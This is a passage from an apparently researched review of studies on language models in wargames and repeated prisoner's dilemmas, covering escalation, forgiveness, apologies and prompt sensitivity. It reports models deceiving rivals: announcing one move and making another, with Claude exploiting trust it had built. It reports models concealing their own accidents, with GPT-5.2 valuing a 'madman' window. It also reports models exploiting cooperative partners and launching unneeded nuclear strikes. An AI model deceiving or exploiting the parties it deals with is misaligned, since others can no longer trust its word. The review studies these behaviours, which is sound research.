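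Chupilkin's games isolate the decision to attack first, because the first attack ends the game. When two models knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, compared with 65% when they did not know the length. Nobody can retaliate after the last period, so attacking then is safe. A player who expects that attack has a reason to attack one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each period before that. Adding a third player to the game of unknown length raised the share of games that ended in war to 81.3%.

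*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of single decisions, put 76 crisis scenarios to eight models. The options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and a nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all the nuclear answers were threats, and no model chose a strike in 2% or more of its answers.

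The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also varied by country, with models choosing nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since real countries have different nuclear doctrines.

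A small informal test of newer models found a stronger effect of names. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the other side's civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. If retaliation varies in the same way, a model has no single response multiplier, and a designer would have to measure one for each likely opponent.

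The wording of a prompt can matter even more than the names in it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a contest over resources. The country has the only nuclear weapons, a launch wins at once, and nobody can retaliate. The prompt does not mention civilians and says that the leadership expects to win. When the country was already far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched in 100% of runs in English and 97% in Japanese.

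Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. With the same English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Just adding an instruction to write out its analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. These launches were unnecessary attacks on an opponent that could not hit back, so they provide little evidence of how the models would respond to being attacked.

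### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

The best record of models responding to each other comes from Payne. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their own move and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously, so a model could respond only to what its rival had done in earlier turns.

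The models picked from 30 options described in words, and Payne gave each option a hidden number. Returning all forces to their starting positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, and announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125. A limited nuclear strike on a military target is 450, a threat to destroy major cities is 850, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Eight concessions, from symbolic restraint to complete surrender, have negative numbers. The side with the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game.

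In 95% of the games, at least one side made a move of 450 or more, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That may slightly overstate use, because two of the options above 450 are threats. Such moves can also be rare and still appear in most games, because an average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 moves. If each move had a 10% chance of reaching 450, 96% of games that long would contain at least one such move. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, no model made moves that severe more than 11% of the time.

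Payne also found that rivals de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level acts, meaning moves of 125 or more. For moves of 450 or more, the figure was 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. Threats in the form "if you do this, we will do that" did little better, with 27% of 285 preceding a de-escalation.

Nuclear threats and strikes seem to have rarely made a rival back down, but these numbers are not enough to establish over-retaliation. The remaining 75% includes both rivals that escalated and rivals that held steady. A model can also escalate from its own last move and still return less than it received, as when it goes from 175 to 350 after a strike of 450. Payne also gives no rate of de-escalation after milder acts, so a reader cannot tell whether nuclear acts made de-escalation more or less likely than usual.

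The hidden numbers cannot be used to calculate a response multiplier either, because they rank options without measuring harm. A threat against cities scores 850, and a campaign of several nuclear strikes scores 725. A model that answered the strikes with the threat would appear to have returned more than it received, even though the threat destroyed nothing.

### Whether the models stepped down

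No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move any of them made was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of moves. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that models would reduce the level of violence but never concede.

Reducing violence is enough to damp a series of reprisals, so the models' failure to use the available concessions is weaker evidence against restraint than it may seem. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. One included a warning that inaction or backing down would look like weakness, and another included a warning that defeat would mean the end of the government.

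Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for the full 40 turns without either going above 125, although one side slowly lost territory. In the game between two copies of Claude, both escalated quickly, and one had won by turn 7. These results fit the idea that growth depends on both sides' replies together, but there was only one game per model, and the two games used different scenarios.

### How the models handled accidents

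Payne's simulation included accidents known only to the side that had them. Whenever a model chose a move of 125 or more, the game had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on how high the model itself had rated the risk of miscalculation.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86%) and on 46 turns in all. The prompts invited models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none did. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and called this a "madman" window.

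Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining other people's conduct by their character instead of their circumstances. But rivals had little reason to suspect an accident, because no model had admitted to one and models often went beyond their announced moves on purpose. An admission might not have been believable either.

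A model can show contrition without apologizing, by accepting a reprisal for its own accident, but Payne does not report whether any model did so or how large the rivals' next moves were. Because chance decided when accidents happened, they come close to an experiment on retaliation. A researcher could compare what rivals did after an accident with what they did after a turn in which the same intended move went through unchanged. Payne has published the game's code and full results, so someone could attempt this now, although there were only 46 accidents and at least two of them ended a game.

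### Announcements the models did not keep

The table compares each move a model announced with the move it made, to show how far rivals could trust its announcements. A move counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the announcement. The win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Moves that matched | Moves at least 50 points above | Moves at least 50 points below |
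|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's overall rate doesn't show how its behavior differed between mild and severe moves. It kept to its announcement in 84% of moves below 200, but went further than announced in 70% of moves between 200 and 500 and in 60% of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

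Part of the pattern could come from the way Payne sorted the moves. A move that overshoots its announcement is more likely to be in a higher group, so the higher groups would contain more overshoots even if Claude had no such strategy. But Claude's written reasoning supports Payne's interpretation. In one game, it described a sudden escalation as exploiting its rivals' expectation of continued restraint. An agent could use the same tactic with announced conciliatory steps.

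### The cost of GPT-5.2's restraint

GPT-5.2's record is the strongest evidence in these studies against holding back. In games without a deadline, its average move was 78, compared with 187 for Claude. It lost all four games against the other models, three to Claude and one to Gemini. Its rivals detected that it would not respond in kind and escalated further than it did. Claude wrote in one game that "their own repeated de-escalation undermines their deterrent threats".

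Across the tournament, GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to carry them out. Its rivals were therefore exploiting its bluffing as well as its restraint. An agent that always retaliated with 80% of the force it received, and never threatened more, might have fared better because its responses would have been dependable.

A larger problem is that the rules made a player who showed restraint lose. Suppose one side plays 100 every turn. If the other side also plays 100, no territory changes hands, but if it plays 80, it loses a fixed amount of territory each turn until the game ends. With a smaller discount, it still loses, but more slowly. Both sides' forces suffer damage, but the winner is whoever holds more territory, regardless of how much of its army is left. In effect, every player is the kind of rival that cares only about coming out ahead,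 and any discount fails against that kind of rival.

The result is still useful because Claude worked out from a few turns of play, not from the rules, that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and took advantage of it. Designers of a restrained agent should expect a capable opponent to do the same wherever it has something to gain.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2's average move rose to 200. It made a move of 450 or more in every game and won six of eight. Its earlier restraint then helped it. In a game about the survival of a regime, it announced 350 on turn 18 but played only 80. On turn 19, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

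The change fits Chupilkin's finding about known endings, and it may help explain why GPT-5.2 launched so readily in Touchent's final round. It also means an owner can't assume an agent that was restrained in an open-ended test will stay restrained when time is running out. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stakes. In one deadline scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

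### Criticisms of the simulations

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because wargames are a way of studying human judgement and games between models produce data only about models. This is a serious objection to using Payne's results to predict how governments would behave, as Payne partly hopes to do. It matters much less to someone who plans to deploy a model as an agent and wants to know what the model will do.

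One proposed explanation for the escalation is the models' training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. This material contains far more reasoning about escalating than about backing down. The explanation is plausible, but it does not easily account for why three models presumably trained on much the same texts behaved so differently.

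Payne does not appear to have published a reply, but the original paper addresses a related worry, that Cold War-style country profiles steered the models. Each model played both countries and kept its own style in either role. This suggests that the profiles don't explain the differences between models, though they could still have made all three more aggressive. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear states played by AI, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* they say they think the cause of escalation is still unknown.

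The LessWrong post criticises the accident rule, which could only make a move more severe. Payne's totals include the altered moves, so some of the recorded aggression came from this rule and not from the models' choices. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe move and once because Gemini chose it deliberately. The post also objects that the game rewarded aggression, which is the most damaging criticism for anyone using the tournament to judge whether restraint is a good strategy.

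Forced choices are another weakness because a fixed list may leave out the reply a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all the nuclear topics in the test, they chose it 40 times, mostly to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. At least one of two expert coders matched 28 of the 40 replies the models proposed to the model's usual answer. Of the remaining 12, eight leaned towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. A fixed list therefore seems to make models look slightly more forceful than they are, but not by enough to explain Payne's results.

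The small number of games is a more serious limitation. Payne's 21 games covered seven scenarios, so any one pair of models rarely, if ever, played the same scenario twice. The same model often answers the same crisis question differently across runs, so a single game could easily have gone another way. Nobody appears to have repeated the tournament with later models.

Payne also had no human players in the same game, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the setting. The setting could matter because wargames give human players a strong bias toward action, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

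A different setting can produce different results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes hundreds of simulated runs in which a model received military doctrine and historical cases and had to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use was usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. The article gives no rates, so its results are hard to compare with Payne's, but the pauses suggest that models can stop short of victory when the game does not encourage them to pursue it.

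### Instructions and training that reduce escalation

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* provides the most direct test of whether an instruction can reduce escalation. It reran Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. A country's average escalation score was 6.37 with the ordinary prompt. The score fell to 2.76 when the model was asked to write down de-escalation strategies before acting, to 4.61 when it was asked to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions, and to 3.33 when its output was made much less random. A 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference, which suggests that the model needed to apply the idea to its own situation.

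Even with the best instruction, the countries were still escalating by the end, with an average score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without the instruction. All eight countries received the same instruction, so the experiment shows what happens when everyone holds back. It did not score whether countries achieved their aims. It also did not put one restrained country against seven ordinary ones, which is the test an owner would most want to see after GPT-5.2's losses.

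Training probably also matters, but the evidence is thin. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, but cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details. In Rivera and colleagues' study, the one model without such training, GPT-4-Base, escalated most, but it also had less information because its limited memory could not hold the history of past actions. Neither study trained a model specifically to retaliate less.

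### What it would take to measure a response multiplier

A study of over-retaliation would need to vary only the size of the provocation and include cases with no provocation. The table shows why, using two invented models. Model P returns 70% of the hostility it receives and always adds 3 units, while model Q returns 120% of what it receives.

| Provocation received | Model P's reply | Model Q's reply |
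|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 17 | 24 |
| 40 | 31 | 48 |

P would look more dangerous than Q in a test that used only provocations of 5 units. P also starts conflicts, which Q never does. Yet two copies of P settle at 10 units each, even after a provocation of 40, while any accident between two copies of Q starts an exchange that grows without limit. P's constant 3 units act like grievance in Richardson's equations. Counting first strikes detects only this constant part. To show whether reprisals will fade, a test has to measure how the reply changes as the provocation grows.

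Harm must also be measured in real units, such as minutes of interrupted service or money lost, so that a reply of 20 does twice the damage of a reply of 10. The model should see the provocation before it replies, because simultaneous moves, like Payne's, mix retaliation with attempts to anticipate the rival. It should be free to do nothing, send a message or choose any size of reply. Writing the earlier rounds in advance, as Touchent does, would help because an experimenter could then change only the opponent's last move.

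Existing measures of retaliation do not show whether a model returns more than it receives. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) calculates the correlation between the punishment a player receives in one round and the punishment it sends in the next. An agent that always returns half of what it receives and one that always returns double would both have a correlation of 1. The paper does show why a baseline is needed. Its models often punished the players who had contributed most, which in people can be a form of revenge, but they did so from the first round, before anyone had punished them. Research on the prisoner's dilemma records replies to single acts. Most of the models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cooperated after fewer than one in ten defections, but every defection in that game is the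 same size, so the results cannot show whether a model's response was proportionate.

The scoring should not reward a player for attacking harder than its rival, or should do so only in a separate condition. One version could score each side on the service it keeps running, regardless of how the other fares, and another could reward finishing ahead. If a model returned less than it received in the first version and more in the second, its owner would know that the incentives were causing the escalation. It would also be useful to run the same comparison with and without a known end, given how sharply GPT-5.2 changed.

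Each condition would need many runs. If a model's replies to a provocation of 10 units typically vary by 5 units around their average, a hundred runs would be enough to estimate the multiplier to within about 0.1, and an estimate to within 0.05 would take about 400. This precision matters near 1, because reprisals between two agents fade if both have multipliers of 0.9 and grow if both have multipliers of 1.1. To show that models retaliate more than people do, researchers would also have to test human players with the same provocations and scoring.

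## Whether language models forgive, and whether they exploit forgiveness

An owner setting a discount needs to know whether the language model on the other side will forgive a hostile act, and whether it will start attacking for profit if it discovers that its opponent forgives.

An early study by Akata and colleagues, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), found that GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner had defected just once. Later models range from almost always forgiving a defection to almost never doing so.

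### Forgiveness in long and short games

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma between language models and classic programs such as tit for tat. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each. After every phase, strategies gained or lost copies depending on how well they had scored. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, which the models knew.

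The chance that a match ends after any given round affects how much forgiveness is safe. With these payoffs, a player in a very long game can forgive up to a third of defections without making defection profitable. But if that chance is d, the punishment arrives only with probability 1 − d, and the limit falls to 1 − (T − R)/[(1 − d)(R − S)]. The table compares this limit with how often each model cooperated just after being exploited, meaning that the model had cooperated and its opponent had defected.

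| Chance that the match ends after each round | Safe chance of forgiving | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 10%, with a random player always present | 26% | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| 10%, mostly language models | 26% | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |
| 25% | 11% | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| 75% | None | 16.7% | 0% | – |

Gemini stayed well inside the limit whenever there was one. GPT-4o mini went over it when the chance of ending rose to 25%, mainly because the limit fell to 11% and the model did not become stricter to match. Its rate of forgiveness also tripled when its opponents were mostly other language models, although the chance of ending was still 10%. So an owner can't look up a single rate of forgiveness for a model.

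When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had died out by the third phase, while Gemini cooperated in 2.2% and finished with 16 of the 24 places. The cooperative model clearly lost to the ruthless one, but this is weak evidence about forgiveness because three matches in four lasted a single round. GPT-4o mini lost mainly because it opened by cooperating. When the chance was 10%, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one copy could easily be luck.

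In their tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini returned to cooperation only 20% of the time after defecting against a player who had cooperated, compared with 33% for GPT-4o mini. Some of those players moved at random, and defecting against them is sensible. But once both sides were cooperating, Gemini rarely defected. Outside the 75% tournament, the 2.5 Flash version cooperated again after at least 98% of rounds of mutual cooperation. So Gemini seems more likely to exploit a forgiving opponent after a dispute has started.

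### Programs that models wrote in advance

Those tournaments had no accidental moves. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) included them, but tested programs that the models had written beforehand instead of asking the models for each move. Four models each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then turned them into code. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10% chance that each move would be flipped.

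A simulation called a Moran process then showed which attitude would spread. It started with 12 players, four of each attitude. For every match, each player drew one of its attitude's 25 programs at random. At each step the process copied one player, favouring those with high scores, and the copy replaced another player. It stopped when all 12 had the same attitude. If scores made no difference, each attitude would take over in a third of the runs.

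With the standard prompt, errors raised the share of runs that ended with 12 aggressive players from 2% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and to 14% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 14% to 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four shares stayed below a third, so aggressive players were still at a disadvantage, though a much smaller one.

Part of the reason is that cooperative players have more to lose from errors. When a tenth of moves go wrong, the average score of two tit-for-tat players falls from 3 points a round to 2.25. The score of two players who always try to defect rises from 1 point to 1.29, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. Errors therefore cut the gap between the two pairs from 2 points to just under 1.

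This makes some way of handling errors seem valuable, but it doesn't show whether the programs forgave too little or too much. Cooperative programs that rarely forgave each other would have wasted many rounds on reprisals, while programs that forgave aggressive players too readily would have let them score more points. Either fault would help aggression spread, so we can't tell them apart by the number of takeovers. Zúñiga Bolívar has released the programs, so someone could run each one and count how often it cooperates after a defection.

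### Apologies and payments

An agent that has done harm may be able to make forgiveness more likely by apologizing. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models, each playing a copy of itself. The experimenters fixed the outcome of the first round in the prompt, for example by telling one agent that it had defected and its opponent had cooperated. Each agent then decided whether to send an apology of up to 30 words and gave its reason. After seeing each other's messages, both made one more move.

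GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes apologised after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised every time its opponent had exploited it, at least when the prompt gave no earlier history. After exploiting its opponent, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the previous round, but 23% if only Claude had.

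In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its opponent's penalty points. The table covers cases where one agent had exploited the other. The first two columns of figures come from the first experiment, and the rest from the second.

| Model | Exploiter cooperated after apologising | Victim cooperated after the apology | Exploiter paid | Both cooperated after a payment | Victim cooperated, with or without payment |
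|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 58 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 | 32 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 21 of 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 60 |

Gemini's results in the first experiment look like contrition. The agent that had done wrong almost always cooperated, while the victim retaliated about half the time. Two players using contrite tit for tat would return to cooperation after that, but the experiment stopped after one move, so it can't show whether Gemini would have accepted the retaliation. GPT-5.5 behaved more like an unconditional forgiver once payments were possible.

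GPT-5.5 forgave often enough for an opponent to profit by defecting if it discovered this, although no opponent in the experiment had the chance to try. It forgave at least 18 of 20 times under each of the three sets of penalties. In a long game, the highest chance of forgiving that doesn't make defection profitable would be two thirds under one set, three quarters under another, and zero under the third, because there a defection saves as many points as a certain reprisal takes away.

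An apology did not reliably predict what the sender would do next. After exploiting its opponent and apologising, Mistral defected again about half the time. Claude did so about a quarter of the time, compared with 59% when it had not apologised, so its apologies were somewhat informative. The exploiting agent's stated reason added little. When that reason was "repair trust", both sides cooperated next in about 74% of Claude's cases and 23% of Mistral's.

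Payments worked no more consistently. Gemini's victims cooperated after all eight payments but after only four of the 22 apologies made without a payment. For Claude, mutual cooperation was less common after a payment (3 of 14 cases) than after a bare apology (9 of 16). The models chose when to pay, so even Gemini's result may reflect something else about those eight cases. An experimenter could settle this by assigning payments at random.

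Some of the apparent hostility may have been confusion. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both sides choose Option A to cooperate. One Claude agent transferred two penalty points, recommended Option A to both sides and then defected, as did its opponent. A designer who saw only the moves would conclude that both agents were unforgiving. The remedy would be clearer labels, because discounting retaliation would not correct a misunderstanding of the game.

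Making amends by action also worked in one example. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two Gemini Pro agents chose how much to produce in a market where higher total output reduced both sides' profits. They settled at 3.75 units each. The experimenters then made one agent raise its output by 1.875 units, and the other raised its own by 1.25 in response. When the first agent cut back to 2.5 units, the other returned to 3.75.

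That is a response multiplier of about two thirds, and a rare case in which a model could choose the size of its reply. But it comes from a single illustrative run. Self-interest also explains some of the increase, because the agent's most profitable output against the higher figure was about 4.7 units, and it chose 5. Only the last 0.3 units reduced its profit. In a related game, Yao and colleagues instructed agents to match cooperation and punish exploitation, so the prompt may explain much of this kind of behaviour.

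### Telling a generous partner from an extortionate one

A model that cannot recognise generosity will neither deliberately exploit it nor reward it. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had five small open models play 30 rounds against generous and extortionate programs adapted from Hilbe and colleagues' experiment with students. The students cooperated 34 percentage points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. Among the models trained to reason before answering, the difference was 53 points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Olmo.

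The two models without that training did worse. Gemma cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, and Llama cooperated somewhat more with the extortionate ones. Llama was also 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a program had exploited it than after it and the program had both cooperated. Protecting an agent like this from exploitation matters more than reducing its retaliation further.

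Qwen's written reasoning shows how a model can fail to return generosity without trying to exploit it. Qwen calculated that, against an opponent that cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points in a single round and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more. The arithmetic is correct for one round but ignores what the opponent will do next. When Jung and colleagues added a sentence saying that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score, Qwen's difference rose from 53 to 80 points. Most of the change came from steadier cooperation with generous programs.

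They also found a hint of deliberate exploitation. In single rounds against strangers, each model saw a score from −5 to 5 that summarised the stranger's past cooperation. When the prompt said that nobody would record the choice, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a score of 5 than against those with a score of 4. The deviation was small, and the models still generally cooperated with trustworthy strangers. All five models are also much weaker than those companies would probably use to defend a network.

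### How much the prompt changes the result

Much of this behaviour may depend on details that an experimenter regards as trivial. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, run 30 times for each version of the prompt. They gave every agent the persona of a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff, and varied the format of the text. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a paragraph of plain prose, but 23.0% of the time when it was a descriptive bullet list.

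The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of variation produced between two copies of a model.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Changing the format in which agents saw past rounds had little effect, and the effect was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2. Rewording the game had a moderate effect on GPT-5.2 and small effects on the other models. The format of the persona had a very large effect on two models and hardly any on DeepSeek, so we can learn little about whether one model has this weakness by testing another.

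The effect was often larger when a model played a copy of itself. Switching from prose to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Each copy was responding to an opponent that the new format had also made less cooperative. A test against simple programs could therefore badly underestimate the effect when two such agents meet.

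*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), a position paper by the same team, shows that the format of a persona can change how often a model exploits a cooperator. GPT-5.2 played a program that always cooperates, earning 3 points for each round in which it cooperated and 5 for each in which it defected. It averaged 2 points more per round when the persona was in a table than when it was in plain prose. Since 2 points is the largest possible difference, it must have defected in every round with the table and in none with the prose. With a bullet list, it defected in about 27% of rounds.

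The two versions of the prompt might not mean quite the same thing, because a bullet list may put more weight on winning than a sentence does. This hardly matters to an agent's owner, since people who write prompts choose between lists and sentences without expecting the choice to determine whether the agent exploits its partners. A more important limit is that Ye and colleagues told every agent to be strategic. Models without that persona may be less sensitive to format.

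These audits cast more doubt on some findings than on others. Errors made aggressive takeovers more common for all four of Zúñiga Bolívar's models under each of three styles of prompt, so the direction of that effect looks fairly secure. Its size looks less secure, because asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its strategies raised aggressive takeovers from 2% to 23% even without errors, almost as large an increase as errors caused under the standard prompt.

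Payne and Alloui-Cros used the same wording for every model, and Ufeoshi and colleagues varied the penalties and the history but not the format. The rates of forgiveness they found could change a great deal under another prompt. Still, Google's models forgave less often than OpenAI's in both studies, even though the studies used different models and prompts. That difference may be real, but a designer could not safely build either study's rates into an agent. The same caution applies to GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's nuclear crises.

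### What an owner would have to measure

The owner of a real agent would need to know its error rate before setting a discount. People could review a random sample of the agent's own actions and another of the acts it classed as hostile. They would measure the two error rates separately because contrition helps only with errors in the agent's own actions. If the true rate for either is 1%, a sample of 2,500 would estimate it to within about 0.4 percentage points.

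The owner would also need to know how opponents respond to leniency. The agent could forgive nothing for some periods, a tenth of attacks for others and a third for the rest, in random order. The owner would compare how often opponents attacked unprovoked at each setting. Detecting a rise in unprovoked attacks from 2% to 4% of rounds would take roughly 1,100 rounds at each setting, or more if attacks come in clusters. Each period must also last long enough for opponents to notice the change and have a chance to exploit it.

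Both measurements would have to hold up when the prompts change. An owner can test its own agent with several formats and wordings. It usually can't see the opponent's prompt, so it could run likely opponents in a laboratory with many prompts and plan for the worst plausible result.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an error in 1% of moves, two well-meaning agents each gain 0.07 points a round if they forgive half of all defections instead of a tenth. Against an opponent that defects every other round, the more forgiving agent loses 0.4 points a round. The extra forgiveness therefore helps only if the chance of meeting such an opponent is below about 15%. The true threshold is lower, because a self-interested opponent has a reason to defect when half of its defections go unpunished but not when only a tenth do.

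It would be hard to be confident of a figure below 15%, because a change of format can turn GPT-5.2 from never exploiting a cooperative partner to always doing so, and an owner could rewrite the opponent's prompt overnight. The agent would have to keep counting unprovoked attacks after deployment and forgive less when they become more frequent.
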